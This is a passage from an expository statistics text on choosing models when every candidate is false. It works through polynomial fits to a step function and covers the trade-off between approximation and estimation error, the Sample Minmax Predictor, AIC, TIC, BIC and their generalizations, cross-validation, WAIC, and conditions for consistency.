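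By the formula for the divergence between two normals with the same variance, the approximation error here is half the average squared gap between the step and the closest polynomial. Legendre polynomials make this easy to calculate. They are a sequence of polynomials P0, P1, P2 and so on, with one of each degree, and the average over x of the product of any two different ones is zero. The average square of Pj is 1/(2j + 1). In terms of them,

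sign(x) = 1.5 P1(x) − 0.875 P3(x) + 0.6875 P5(x) − …

and the closest polynomial of degree d consists of the terms up to Pd. The average square of the step is 1. The straight line 1.5x accounts for 1.5²/3, or 0.75, which leaves 0.25 and an approximation error of 0.125. The cubic term accounts for another 0.875²/7, or 0.109, which brings the approximation error down to 0.0703. The even terms are all zero because the step is antisymmetric, so an even degree adds a parameter without getting any closer.

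Adding (d + 1)/(2n) for estimation error gives the expected divergence of the fitted polynomial. This assumes J = K, which is only approximately true here.

| Degree | Approximation error (nats) | Total, n = 50 | Total, n = 100 | Total, n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1250 | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.0703 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.0488 | 0.109 | 0.079 | 0.052 |
| 7 | 0.0374 | 0.117 | 0.077 | 0.041 |
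| 9 | 0.0303 | 0.130 | 0.080 | 0.035 |

The best degree is 5 with 50 observations and 7 with 100. With 1,000, the total falls until degree 23, where it is 0.025, with an approximation error of 0.013 and an estimation error of 0.012.

Raising the degree by two adds two parameters, which increases the estimation error by 1/n. This reduces the total divergence if the approximation error falls by more than 1/n. Going from degree 1 to 3 lowers the approximation error by 0.055, so it reduces the total once there are at least 19 observations. The minimum is 47 observations for going from 3 to 5, 88 for 5 to 7, and 141 for 7 to 9.

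At high degrees the approximation error is close to 1/(πk), where k = d + 1 is the number of coefficients. The total is then about 1/(πk) + k/2n, which is smallest at

k ≈ √(2n/π).

This gives 25 coefficients for 1,000 observations, compared with 24 from the exact approximation errors, and 80 coefficients for 10,000 observations. The best model grows roughly with the square root of the sample size and is never true. Hjort's slides sum up the general advice as "More data: more sophistication." If the step had been a cubic curve instead, the approximation error would have been zero from degree 3 onward, and the best degree would have stayed at 3 for every large sample.

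The total divergence at the best degree is about 0.80/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. With a true model of fixed size, ten times as much would be enough.

Zeevi and Meir found a similar pattern for mixtures of simple densities, such as the Gaussian mixtures in the galaxy example. They measured error by the squared Hellinger distance, a symmetric measure that never exceeds the KL divergence. Their bound on the approximation error falls in proportion to 1 over the number of components, apart from a small fixed term, while the estimation error rises with the number of components and falls with the sample size. The best number of components therefore grows with the square root of the sample size. Choi and colleagues found that larger samples of galaxies led to more components, and any method designed to keep KL divergence small should produce some of that growth. Barron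 and Cover's index of resolvability describes the same tradeoff for much more general lists of models.

The approximation k/2n is rough in small samples. For a true linear model with k coefficients, known noise variance and normally distributed inputs, Mourtada and Gaïffas show that the estimation error is exactly k/(2(n − k − 1)). With six coefficients and 50 observations, that is 0.070, compared with 0.060 from k/2n. The step example has different inputs, but a correction of that size would make the cubic better than degree 5 at n = 50, since they are only 0.0015 nats apart in the table. With 24 coefficients and 1,000 observations, the correction is 0.0003.

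### How false a smaller model can be

The same arithmetic shows when an analyst should use a model known to leave something out. In Sober's example of two populations of corn, the model with a common mean has one parameter fewer than the model with two means. If the true means differ by δ inches, the common mean is off by δ/2 for every plant, and with a standard deviation of five inches the approximation error is (δ/2)²/50, or δ²/200. Estimating the second mean adds 1/(2n) of estimation error, which is 1/200 for 100 plants. The two errors are equal when δ is one inch, the threshold in Sober's example.

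*Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (Hjort, 2026) studies the general version, in which the true model has one more parameter than the fitted model. Leaving the parameter out adds bias but reduces sampling variability. Hjort finds a "tolerance radius" around the smaller model, within which the smaller model gives more precise estimates. The radius shrinks as the sample grows. In the corn example, it is one inch with 50 plants per population and half an inch with 200. The smaller model can therefore be the right choice for a pilot study but the wrong one for a full trial of the same populations.

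### How misfit changes the estimation error

Counting parameters gives the estimation error only when J and K agree. For linear regression with known noise variance, the trace has a simple form, which follows from the formulas in a set of lecture notes titled *Model Selection*:

tr(J⁻¹K) = average of (squared error around the closest curve ÷ noise variance) × (leverage of x).

The leverage of an input measures how strongly an observation there affects the fitted curve. For a straight line with x uniform between −1 and 1, the leverage is 1 + 3x², so it is four times as large at the ends as in the middle. The average leverage is 2, the number of parameters.

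In the step example, the closest line is 1.5x. An observation at x differs from this line because of the noise, which has variance 1, and because the line differs from the step by 1 − 1.5|x|, up to sign. The average squared error around the line at x is therefore 1 + (1 − 1.5|x|)².

| Position | Average squared error around the line | Leverage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x = ±2/3 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
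| x = ±1 | 1.25 | 4 | 5 |

The average of the product over all x is 2.35, so the line's estimation error is 2.35/(2n) instead of 2/(2n). The misfit acts like additional noise. The line passes above the step in some places and below it in others, so the slope now depends on which inputs happen to be in the sample.

The difference is small here, adding 0.0035 nats to a total of 0.145 with 50 observations. For the cubic the trace is 4.40 instead of 4, and the excess stays close to 0.4 at higher degrees. Since the difference is almost the same for every candidate, it hardly affects the choice among them.

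It matters much more if the analyst has the noise variance wrong. Suppose the true variance is 9 and the models still assume 1. K is then about nine times as large, and raising the degree by two adds 9/n to the estimation error instead of 1/n. With 1,000 observations, the best degree falls from 23 to 7. An analyst who counted parameters would choose a polynomial with 24 coefficients when one with 8 would predict better.

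Misfit can also reduce the estimation error. For the exponential model of bus waits, J⁻¹K is the variance of the waits divided by the square of their mean. If waits were exponential, this ratio would be 1. Uniform waits between zero and ten minutes vary less, and the ratio is 1/3, so the estimation error is 1/(6n) instead of 1/(2n), although the approximation error is large.

Akaike's criterion uses the number of parameters where Takeuchi's uses an estimate of the trace from the data. The trace equals the number of parameters when the model is true, so the two criteria approximately agree in that case, but they can differ when the model is false.

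### Predicting from outside the model

The trace can be arbitrarily large. For example, consider a normal model with an adjustable mean and variance fixed at 1, fitted to data with variance σ². Maximum likelihood estimates the mean by the sample average, and its estimation error is exactly σ²/(2n). This error has no upper bound because the model doesn't restrict the variance of the real data.

Mourtada and Gaïffas (2020), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, show that a better estimate of the mean would not solve this. Any method that reports a member of the model must report a normal with variance 1 around some center, and its excess divergence is half the squared error of that center. If the data are normal with variance σ² and an unknown mean, the sample average is known to minimize the worst-case squared error. So the worst-case excess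 of any such method, over all means, is at least σ²/2n. Since σ² can be arbitrarily large, the worst case over all distributions is infinite.

A method that may report a distribution outside the model can avoid this. Suppose the analyst keeps the sample average as the center and widens the variance from 1 to 1 + 1/n. The average squared distance from a new observation to the sample average is σ²(1 + 1/n), because both of them vary. The average log loss, without the constant that all normals share, is therefore

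½ log(1 + 1/n) + σ²(1 + 1/n) / (2(1 + 1/n)) = ½ log(1 + 1/n) + σ²/2.

The closest member of the model has an average loss of σ²/2 on the same scale. The excess is therefore ½ log(1 + 1/n), or about 1/(2n), whatever the distribution of the data. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that no method has a smaller worst-case excess. Their theorem covers normal models with fixed covariance in any dimension d, where the excess is (d/2) log(1 + 1/n), and requires only independent observations with finite variance.

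The gain is limited because the guarantee is relative to the closest member of the model. If the data are normal with variance 4 and there are 100 observations, the wider normal cuts the excess from 0.020 to 0.005 nats, but the approximation error is still 0.807 nats because the model assumes a variance of 1. Letting the model estimate the variance would reduce the divergence far more.

### The general procedure and its guarantee

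Mourtada and Gaïffas call their general method the Sample Minmax Predictor. To predict y at a new input x, the analyst takes each possible outcome y in turn and does the following:

1. Add the imaginary observation (x, y) to the data and refit the model by maximum likelihood.
2. Record the probability that the refitted model gives to y at x.
3. Once this is done for every outcome, divide the recorded probabilities by their total so that they add up to one.

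The model is refitted for each possible outcome, so the resulting distribution usually matches none of the refitted models. For example, after four heads in four tosses of a coin, maximum likelihood gives tails a probability of zero, and the log loss is infinite if tails comes up. Refitting with an imaginary extra head gives heads a probability of 1, and refitting with an imaginary extra tail instead gives tails a probability of 1/5. Dividing both by their total, 6/5, gives 5/6 for heads and 1/6 for tails, the same result as Laplace's rule of adding one to each count.

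Their theorem for log loss says that

expected excess ≤ E log(total of the recorded probabilities),

where the total is an integral if the outcome is continuous. The theorem requires independent observations from a common distribution, refitted models that exist, and a finite total. It does not require the model to contain p0. For the coin, the total after n tosses is (n + 2)/(n + 1), so the bound is about 1/n.

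The reason is a symmetry between old and new data. Counting the outcome to be predicted, there are n + 1 observations. A model fitted to all of them has an average loss on them no higher than the closest member's. Since any of them could have been the new one, the fitted model's expected loss on the new one is also no higher. The predictor's excess loss is therefore at most the expected gap between its loss on the new outcome and the loss of a model fitted with that outcome included. The procedure chooses the distribution that minimizes this gap for the worst outcome, which makes the gap equal for all outcomes.

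In linear regression with known noise variance, the predictor is a normal centered on the ordinary fitted value, with a standard deviation that increases with the leverage of x. The theorem for this case requires that the inputs and outcomes have finite second moments and that the least-squares fit is unique. The bound depends only on how the inputs are distributed, so it doesn't matter how badly a straight line describes the outcomes. It is also exactly twice the smallest worst-case excess that any method could achieve if the linear model were true. Under two further conditions, the bound for k coefficients is

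(k/n)(1 + Ck/n),

where C is a constant that depends on the inputs. One condition prevents the inputs from lying too close to a plane through the origin with high probability, and the other limits how often extreme inputs occur. The sample must also be large enough relative to k. This restores the usual rate of k/n for a misspecified model, at a cost of at most a factor of two over the k/2n that maximum likelihood achieves in large samples when the model is true.

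For the straight line in the step example, the trace of 2.35 implies an excess of about 1.18/n for maximum likelihood. The same large-sample approximation gives about 0.83/n for the new predictor. With 50 observations, switching to the new predictor reduces the divergence by 0.007 nats, whereas raising the degree from 1 to 5 reduces it by about 0.036. Improving the predictor within a poor model therefore helps less here than choosing a better model.

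The case for leaving the model is stronger in logistic regression, which gives the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Mourtada and Gaïffas assume that the vector of k inputs has length at most R, and they compare predictions with the best logistic model whose coefficient vector has length at most B. A version of their predictor with a penalty on large coefficients has an expected excess of at most

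(e·k + B²R²)/n, where e ≈ 2.718.

Mourtada and Gaïffas cite earlier work showing that, in the worst case, no method confined to the logistic model can do better than the order of BR/√n or k·exp(BR)/n, whichever is smaller. With k = 10, BR = 10 and n = 10,000, the new bound is 0.013, while the limit for methods inside the model is of order 0.1, ignoring constants. Both figures are for the worst case, and Mourtada and Gaïffas note that ordinary logistic regression does much better on favorable data.

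Each prediction requires two logistic regressions, one for each imaginary outcome. This takes more computation than ordinary logistic regression, but it avoids the sampling that Bayesian alternatives need to average predictions over many parameter values. The existing guarantees for those alternatives also contain an extra factor of log n. The new bounds hold on average over samples, and Mourtada and Gaïffas leave open how to guarantee a small excess with high probability. Their method's predictions also do not come from a single set of parameter values. This is not a problem for a forecaster, but EPA's assessor would still need to choose one set to read a benchmark dose off a curve.

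## Estimating the divergence from the data

The calculations for the step function used the true distribution, which an analyst with real data does not have. The analyst can compute the fitted log loss, which is a model's average log loss on the data used to fit it. On average, this is lower than the model's loss on new data, and the gap usually grows with the number of parameters, so ranking models by fitted loss favors the most flexible one. To estimate the average log loss on new data, the analyst can correct the fitted loss with a formula or score each model on observations left out of the fit. The average log loss on new data differs from the KL divergence only by the entropy of p0.

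### Why the fitted loss is too low

In the bus example, maximum likelihood sets the exponential's mean to the average wait in the sample, m̂. The fitted loss is then log m̂ + 1, and the average loss on new passengers is log m̂ + 5/m̂. If the sample averages four minutes, the fitted loss is 2.386 and the loss on new passengers is 2.636, so the fitted loss is too low by 0.250. If the sample averages six minutes, the fitted loss is too high by 0.167. Averaged over all samples of n passengers, the fitted loss is too low by about 1/(3n).

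The general formula uses the curvature J and the variance K from the estimation error calculation. Let L(θ) be the expected log loss of pθ on a new observation, and let Lₙ(θ) be its average log loss on the sample.

1. The data did not choose the pseudo-true value θ*, so Lₙ(θ*) is an unbiased estimate of L(θ*).
2. Fitting moves the parameters from θ* to θ̂, the lowest point of Lₙ. Near that point Lₙ has a curvature of about J, so the move lowers the loss on the sample by about ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀJ(θ̂ − θ*).
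3. The lowest point of L is θ*, so the same move raises the expected loss on new data. The increase is also about ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀJ(θ̂ − θ*).
4. Each of these amounts averages tr(J⁻¹K)/2n over samples. The fitted loss is therefore too low by about tr(J⁻¹K)/n per observation.

Half of the bias comes from fitting, and the other half, the estimation error, comes from predicting new data with estimated parameters. Lv and Liu (2010), in *Model selection principles in misspecified models*, prove the result for each half separately for generalized linear models, which include linear, logistic and Poisson regression.

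The halves are exact for the normal model with variance fixed at 1. If the data have variance σ², the fitted loss averages σ²/(2n) less than the closest member's loss, and the loss on new data averages σ²/(2n) more.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) say in *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* that the argument needs more care than textbooks usually give it. The terms left out in steps 2 and 3 are small in almost every large sample, but their average may not be. For example, n tosses of a fair coin all come up heads with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the fitted model's log loss on new tosses is then infinite, so the expected log loss is infinite for every n. Li and colleagues give conditions that exclude such cases, including a limit on the average fourth power of the estimation error in θ̂. Their proof also covers time series in which distant observations are nearly independent.

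### Akaike's and Takeuchi's criteria

For the whole sample, the correction is n times as large, or tr(J⁻¹K) nats. AIC replaces it with the number of parameters, k:

AIC = 2 × (total fitted log loss) + 2k.

The factor of 2 is a convention. Half the difference between two models' AICs estimates the difference in their total log loss on n new observations. The criterion that Takeuchi proposed in 1976 (TIC) keeps the trace and estimates it from the data:

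TIC = 2 × (total fitted log loss) + 2 tr(Ĵ⁻¹K̂).

Ĵ is the average second derivative of the log loss over the sample, at the fitted parameters. K̂ is the average squared first derivative. With several parameters, K̂ contains the average product of each pair of first derivatives.

AIC assumes that J and K are equal, which is true if the model contains p0 and approximately true if some member is very close to p0. As de Leeuw explains, Akaike concentrated on models that are "not too false", for which the divergence summed over the whole sample is about as large as the number of parameters. The straight line fitted to the step function is far outside this range, since it has two parameters and its total approximation error with 1,000 observations is 125 nats.

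Even so, AIC's correction for the line is nearly right. It adds 2 nats to the total fitted loss, and the correct amount is 2.35. For the cubic it adds 4 instead of 4.40. The cubic's penalty is therefore 2 nats larger than the line's, when it should be 2.05 larger. Even with 50 observations, the cubic's total approximation error is 2.7 nats lower, so an error of 0.05 in the penalty will almost never change the choice. A very false model usually fits much worse than its rivals, and the difference in fit then outweighs any error in the penalty.

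The correction matters more when the data vary much more or less than the model allows. If the noise variance is 9 and the polynomial models assume 1, the correct penalty for two more coefficients is 18 nats, but AIC still adds only 2. Letting the model estimate the variance fixes this, but it doesn't help with heavy tails or with noise that is larger for some inputs than others. Shibata (1989), in *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection*, shows that the trace for a normal model that estimates both its mean and its variance is (κ + 1)/2, where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Normal data have a kurtosis of 3, so the trace is 2, the number of parameters. For uniform data it is 1.4, and for double exponential data it is 3.5.

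### The noise in an estimated correction

TIC has a smaller bias than AIC in large samples, but its correction varies from sample to sample. Kitagawa and Konishi (2009), in *Bias and variance reduction techniques for bootstrap information criteria*, point out that AIC's correction does not vary, because it does not depend on any unknown quantity.

In the step example, TIC's estimate of the 2.35 correction has a standard deviation of about 0.5 with 50 observations. AIC's error of 0.35 is smaller than that, and about equal to TIC's standard deviation with 100 observations. The choice between the line and the cubic depends on the difference between their corrections, which AIC gets wrong by 0.05. TIC's estimate of this difference has a standard deviation of at least 0.57 with 50 observations and 0.13 with 1,000, so AIC is more accurate at both sample sizes.

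The problem gets worse as models grow. A polynomial with 24 coefficients has a K with 300 different entries to estimate. Heavy tails also make estimation harder, because a large kurtosis depends on rare extreme observations that a small sample may not contain. According to *Improving the Performance and Stability of TIC and ICE* (2023), analysts seldom use TIC, partly because its trace is numerically unstable and takes a lot of computation.

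The right correction also depends on whether new observations would come with new inputs. The figure of 2.35 assumes they would. In many experiments the inputs are fixed in advance, like the doses in an animal study, and a repeat would use the same ones. The misfit at each input would then be the same every time. It would not make the fitted line vary, so the correct figure for the line would be 2. But Takeuchi's estimate squares the residuals, which contain the misfit, so it would still come out near 2.35. Shibata shows that the estimate tends to be too high for this reason when the observations do not share a distribution. He considers the error to be on the safe side because it raises the penalty most for the models that fit worst.

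Shibata also extends TIC to estimates other than maximum likelihood estimates. If an analyst divides every regression coefficient by 1 + λ to stabilize the fit, the correction shrinks by the same factor.

The bootstrap estimates the correction without derivatives. The analyst draws a resample of n observations from the data, with replacement, and refits the model to it. The refitted model's loss on the original data minus its loss on the resample estimates the bias, and the analyst averages this difference over many resamples. The method works for almost any way of fitting a model. However, Kitagawa and Konishi show that, in the simplest form of the method, the variance of the total correction from a single resample grows in proportion to n. They reduce this variance by leaving out a part of the difference that averages zero but causes most of the fluctuation.

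### Generalized criteria for regression models

Lv and Liu derive versions of both AIC and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for misspecified generalized linear models. BIC adds k log n to twice the fitted loss, where AIC adds 2k. It approximates the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the whole data set after averaging over a prior distribution for the parameters. Lv and Liu show that the negative of this logarithm estimates the KL divergence from the true distribution of the whole data set to the prior-averaged one, whether or not any candidate is true. AIC instead concerns the fitted model.

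Their criteria compare two covariance matrices. Let X be the table of predictors and Y the column of outcomes. A is what the covariance of XᵀY would be if the model's KL-closest member had generated the outcomes, and B is its covariance under the true distribution. A and B correspond to J and K, summed over observations. Lv and Liu call H = A⁻¹B the covariance contrast matrix, and it is the identity matrix if the model is true. With one parameter, H is the ratio of the true variance to the variance the model implies, which is 1/3 for the exponential model of bus waits.

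| Criterion | Amount added to twice the fitted log loss | Bus example with n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2k | 2.00 |
| GAIC | 2 tr(H) | 0.67 |
| BIC | k log n | 4.61 |
| GBIC | k log n − log det(H) | 5.70 |
| GBICp | k log n + tr(H) − log det(H) | 6.04 |

GAIC, the generalized AIC, has the same form as TIC. GBIC comes from expanding the Bayesian probability around the fitted parameters without assuming that A and B are equal. For GBICp, Lv and Liu also give each model a prior probability proportional to exp(−D), where D is its total estimation error over the sample.

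GBICp is the sum of twice the fitted loss, a complexity penalty of (1 + log n)k, and a misspecification penalty equal to twice the KL divergence between two normal distributions with covariances B and A. In the bus example the misspecification penalty is 0.43, even though the misfit there makes the mean easier to estimate and so lowers the GAIC penalty. An analyst who wants only a small KL divergence for the fitted model has no reason to add the misspecification penalty, because the fitted loss already reflects the approximation error.

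The criteria require an estimate of H. Lv and Liu estimate log det(H) from the squared residuals. For the trace, they first fit a large model to reduce the misfit in the residuals. They then resample the predictors together with these residuals and estimate B from the spread of the results.

### Simulations with false regression models

Lv and Liu tested the criteria on simulated data, with 100 data sets per setting. In one experiment, the data came from a cubic curve with noise variance proportional to |x|, and the candidates were polynomials of degree one to six that assumed constant noise variance. With 80 observations and the lower of two noise levels, AIC chose the cubic in 54 data sets, BIC in 81, GBIC in 91, GAIC in 97 and GBICp in 99. The noise was largest at the extreme inputs, which have the most leverage, so extra coefficients caused more overfitting than their number alone would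 imply.

Another experiment had 80 observations and up to 200 predictors. The outcome depended on five predictors and on the product of the first two, but the candidates were linear models without products. A search algorithm produced a sequence of candidates, and each criterion picked one. Because of the missing product and the noise, no linear model could have a mean squared prediction error below 1.06. These are the results with 200 predictors:

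| Criterion | Median squared prediction error | Median number of irrelevant predictors | Data sets in which it chose exactly the right five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.86 | 14 | 0 |
| BIC | 1.86 | 13.5 | 0 |
| GAIC | 1.30 | 1 | 27 |
| GBIC | 1.79 | 11 | 3 |
| GBICp | 1.23 | 1 | 43 |
| Linear model with the right five | 1.17 | 0 | 100 |

When Lv and Liu added five more relevant predictors with moderate effects, the heavier penalties excluded relevant predictors more often. GAIC kept all ten relevant predictors in 25 data sets and AIC in 78, though GAIC still predicted better, with a median error of 1.81 compared with 2.06 for AIC.

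Some of the gain remains even when the model is correct. In a correctly specified linear regression with 20 observations and six possible predictors, AIC found the right three in 55 data sets, GAIC in 79 and GBICp in 94. AIC's penalty is too small when there are few observations per parameter, even for a true model. For linear regression with normal noise, the usual remedy is AICc, which adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to AIC, with the noise variance counted in k. With 20 observations, this adds 2.7 for the right model and 9.3 for the model with all six predictors.

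### When there are more predictors than observations

Corrections for fitting a model's parameters do not account for the search that selected the model. If an algorithm looks through thousands of predictors for those that happen to fit, the few it selects will look better than they are, even if the trace for each model is exact.

Basu, Feng and Lv (2014), in *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Misspecified Models*, extended GAIC's theory to models whose size grows with the sample size. They also added a penalty to GBICp that depends on p, the number of available predictors. In one experiment with 100 observations and 3,200 predictors, the true model again included the product of two predictors. When the candidate models could include the product, BIC chose exactly the predictors with strong effects in 84% of data sets, GAIC in 72% and the new GBICp in 95%. When the candidates could not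 include it, the figures fell to 0%, 4% and 64%. The true model was the same in both cases, so misspecification caused the drop.

Demirkaya, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale model selection in misspecified generalized linear models*, set the penalty for each predictor at 2 log(p√n) and kept the two terms in H. With 200 observations and 3,200 predictors, this penalty is about 21, compared with 5.3 for BIC. They fitted linear models to an outcome that depended on five predictors through curved functions. Their criterion chose the right five in 95% of data sets, the original GBICp in 4%, and AIC, BIC and GAIC in none. GIC, which allows for the number of predictors but not for misspecification, chose them in 64%. GIC's penalty is also smaller, at about 11 per predictor, so the comparison doesn't show how much the misspecification terms contributed. The two criteria predicted about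 equally well, with mean squared errors of 1.20 for GIC and 1.17 for the new criterion.

Demirkaya and colleagues also prove that the residual-based estimate of H approaches the true H when the model is false. Lv and Liu had shown this only for true models. The proof assumes that the misfit becomes negligible relative to the noise for most observations as the sample grows. A straight line fitted to a step function violates this assumption because its misfit at each input does not shrink with more data.

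### Cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates the loss on new data by holding some data back. In the leave-one-out version, the analyst removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, records the log loss on the removed observation, and repeats this for each of the n observations. The method uses no formula for the bias and does not assume that any candidate is true.

Leave-one-out cross-validation is nevertheless close to TIC in large samples. Let gᵢ be the first derivative of the log loss on observation i at the fitted parameters. Removing that observation shifts the fitted parameters by about J⁻¹gᵢ/n, which raises the loss on it by about gᵢᵀJ⁻¹gᵢ/n. The total increase over all observations is tr(J⁻¹K̂), which is Takeuchi's correction. Stone showed in 1977 that leave-one-out agrees with AIC when the model is true, and Shibata later proved that it agrees with TIC when the model is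 false.

Leave-one-out has very little bias because each fit uses n − 1 observations, but it usually takes n fits where TIC takes one. Linear regression needs only one fit, because dividing each residual by one minus the observation's leverage (scaled so that the leverages add up to k) gives the leave-one-out residual.

V-fold cross-validation takes less computation. The analyst divides the data into V parts, usually five or ten, and predicts each part from a model fitted to the others. Each fit uses fewer observations, so the estimated loss is too high by about tr(J⁻¹K)/(2n(V − 1)) per observation, where K is the variance matrix. This bias favors smaller models. By the large-sample formulas, a polynomial of degree 5 starts to predict the step function better than a cubic at 47 observations. With 50 observations, five-fold cross-validation fits each model to only 40, so on average it favors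 the cubic.

Cross-validation fails when the held-out observations are not independent of the rest. For example, animals from the same litter tend to respond alike, so a model can predict one animal from its littermates, and its estimated loss will be too low for new litters. If the estimated loss rises sharply when the analyst holds out whole litters, or later stretches of a time series, ordinary cross-validation has failed. Another warning sign is that the model with the lowest estimated loss changes with the random division of the data in K-fold, or owes its advantage to one or two observations in leave-one-out.

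### The widely applicable information criterion

A Bayesian analyst usually predicts by averaging the model's distributions over the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data. Sumio Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the log loss of this averaged prediction on new data. For each observation, the analyst computes the log loss of the averaged density and adds a correction, the variance of the observation's log density over the posterior. WAIC is the total over all observations, which many programs multiply by two to match the scale of AIC.

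WAIC's correction adjusts to misspecification without a separate estimate of K. In the normal model with variance fixed at 1 and a flat prior on the mean, the mean has posterior variance 1/n. The log density of an observation at distance d from the sample average then has a posterior variance of about d²/n, and these variances add up over the sample to about σ², the true variance of the data. If σ² is 4, WAIC's correction is about 4, which is correct, whereas AIC's is 1.

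WAIC also applies to some models for which the trace does not exist. In a mixture with more components than the data need, many parameter values give the same distribution, so J has no inverse and the trace is undefined. The larger mixtures in the galaxy example may have this problem.

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) requires only one round of sampling from the posterior, and in large samples its bias is about as small as that of leave-one-out cross-validation. It becomes unreliable when the posterior variance of an individual observation's log density is large, with 0.4 as a common rule-of-thumb limit. In the normal example with 50 observations, an observation exceeds this limit if it is more than about 4.5 units from the average. A related method approximates leave-one-out by reweighting the posterior samples instead of refitting the model. The usual warning sign for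 this method is a Pareto k diagnostic above 0.7, which means that a few samples have most of the weight.

*Posterior Averaging Information Criterion* (Zhou, 2021) proposes another Bayesian criterion, which corrects the log loss averaged over the posterior. The correction is a version of tr(J⁻¹K) that includes the prior, and it doesn't assume a true model. The criterion estimates the loss from predicting with a single parameter value drawn at random from the posterior. In large samples this loss is about tr(J⁻¹K)/2n nats per observation higher than the loss from averaging the predictions over the posterior, so the criterion usually penalizes large models slightly more than WAIC does.

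### A procedure for choosing an estimator

1. Decide what new data will look like. If observations come in groups or in time order, use cross-validation that holds out whole groups or later periods, because AIC, WAIC and ordinary cross-validation can all be too optimistic.
2. If an algorithm built the candidates by searching many predictors, repeat the whole search inside each fold of the cross-validation. Otherwise the held-out data will have helped to choose the predictors.
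3. For a Bayesian model, use WAIC or the reweighted form of leave-one-out. If either gives a warning, refit the model without the observations concerned.
4. For a small set of models fitted by maximum likelihood, start with AIC, or with AICc for linear regression when there are fewer than about 40 observations per parameter.
5. Compare the estimated trace with k for the leading models. If the trace is much larger, look first for a cause that the model can include, such as the wrong noise variance.
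6. If the gap remains, use leave-one-out where refitting is cheap and ten-fold cross-validation with several random divisions where it is not. TIC is a reasonable substitute when the sample is large and the models have few parameters.

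## Choosing the penalty, and what is guaranteed

AIC, TIC and cross-validation all estimate the expected divergence of a fitted model. BIC's penalty is larger than that estimate requires, yet many analysts prefer it. The right penalty depends on the analyst's aim. An analyst may want a fitted model that predicts as well as the best candidate can at the present sample size, which requires keeping the sum of approximation and estimation error small. Another may want to find the smallest of the models that attain the least approximation error, whatever the sample size.

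AIC adds 1 nat per parameter to the total fitted log loss at every sample size. BIC adds ½ log n nats per parameter, which is 2.3 for 100 observations and 3.5 for 1,000.

### Predicting as well as possible at this sample size

The step-function example shows what BIC's larger penalty costs. A polynomial with k coefficients has a fitted loss that is on average k/2n lower than the loss of its closest member. After adding the penalties and leaving out sampling noise, the two criteria rank the polynomials by

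AIC: approximation error + k/2n,

BIC: approximation error + k(log n − 1)/2n.

AIC ranks models by total divergence. BIC ranks them as if estimating each coefficient added log n − 1 times as much divergence as it does, a factor of 5.9 with 1,000 observations.

| Observations | Degree chosen by AIC | Degree chosen by BIC | Total divergence, AIC (nats) | Total divergence, BIC (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
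| 100 | 7 | 3 | 0.077 | 0.090 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 9 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 27 | 0.0080 | 0.0126 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 797 | 221 | 0.00080 | 0.00154 | 1.9 |

Both totals fall as the sample grows, but the ratio between them rises roughly in proportion to the square root of log n. In a real sample, AIC's choice would vary around the best degree, but this adds little to the total, which is flat near its minimum. With 1,000 observations, any odd degree from 15 to 35 has a total within 10% of the best.

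Shibata proved in 1980 and 1981 that AIC is asymptotically efficient, meaning that the squared prediction error of the model it chooses, divided by the smallest error among the candidates, tends to 1 as the sample grows. He assumed that the true regression has infinitely many coefficients, and that the list of candidates lengthens with the sample so that the approximation error tends to zero. BIC lacks this property. The theorem supports AIC when every added parameter brings the model a little closer to the truth and the analyst can keep adding parameters.

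If the list of candidates stops at some size, the advantage disappears in large samples. Haughton's *A Review of some Aspects of Information Criteria for Model Selection* describes a simulation in which the outcome depended on five variables and the largest candidate contained four of them. As the sample grows, AIC and BIC both choose the four-variable model with probability approaching one, because it can come closer to the truth than any other candidate. Even with 1,000 observations, the fitted four-variable model did not always have the smallest KL divergence.

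### Finding the smallest closest model

BIC does better when extra parameters bring no improvement. Suppose the true curve is a straight line and the noise is uniform with variance 1, but the candidates assume normal noise with variance 1, so every candidate is false. Every polynomial model of degree 1 or higher has the same closest member, the true line, with an approximation error of 0.176 nats that extra terms cannot reduce.

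The quadratic then fits better than the line by about Z²/2 nats, where Z is a standard normal variable. AIC chooses the quadratic if this gain exceeds 1, which happens in about 16% of samples however large they are. BIC chooses it if the gain exceeds ½ log n, which happens in 3.2% of samples of 100 and 0.9% of samples of 1,000. Haughton gives the same 16% for a simpler case, and reports that AIC's long-run chance of choosing too large a model is 26.5% when the right size is five parameters and the candidate models have up to ten.

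These mistakes make little difference to prediction. With 1,000 observations, AIC's occasional choice of a quadratic adds about 0.0003 nats to the expected divergence, and BIC's adds about 0.00004. In the step example, BIC's choice added 0.010 nats. BIC is better here mainly if the analyst wants to know whether the curve bends.

BIC can also do worse than AIC when a real effect is small. Suppose 1,000 observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0.07 and variance 1, and the choice is between fixing the mean at zero and estimating it. Fixing it at zero gives a divergence from the truth of 0.00245 nats, while estimating it gives 0.0005 on average. BIC chooses the zero mean in about two samples out of three, and AIC does so in about one out of five.

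Sin and White (1996), in *Information criteria for selecting possibly misspecified parametric models*, give conditions under which a penalty finds the smallest closest model when all the candidates may be false. White is the same Halbert White whose results on misspecified maximum likelihood appeared earlier. For penalties added to the total log loss, the conditions are:

1. The penalty divided by n tends to zero. A model with a larger approximation error loses by an amount proportional to n, so a slower-growing penalty cannot save it.
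2. If two models have the same closest member, the difference between their penalties tends to infinity. Their fitted losses then differ only by a random amount that stays bounded in probability, so any growing penalty eventually outweighs it.
3. If two models have different closest members with equal divergence, the difference between their penalties grows faster than √n. The difference between the total losses of the two members is a sum of n random terms with mean zero, so it fluctuates by an amount of order √n.

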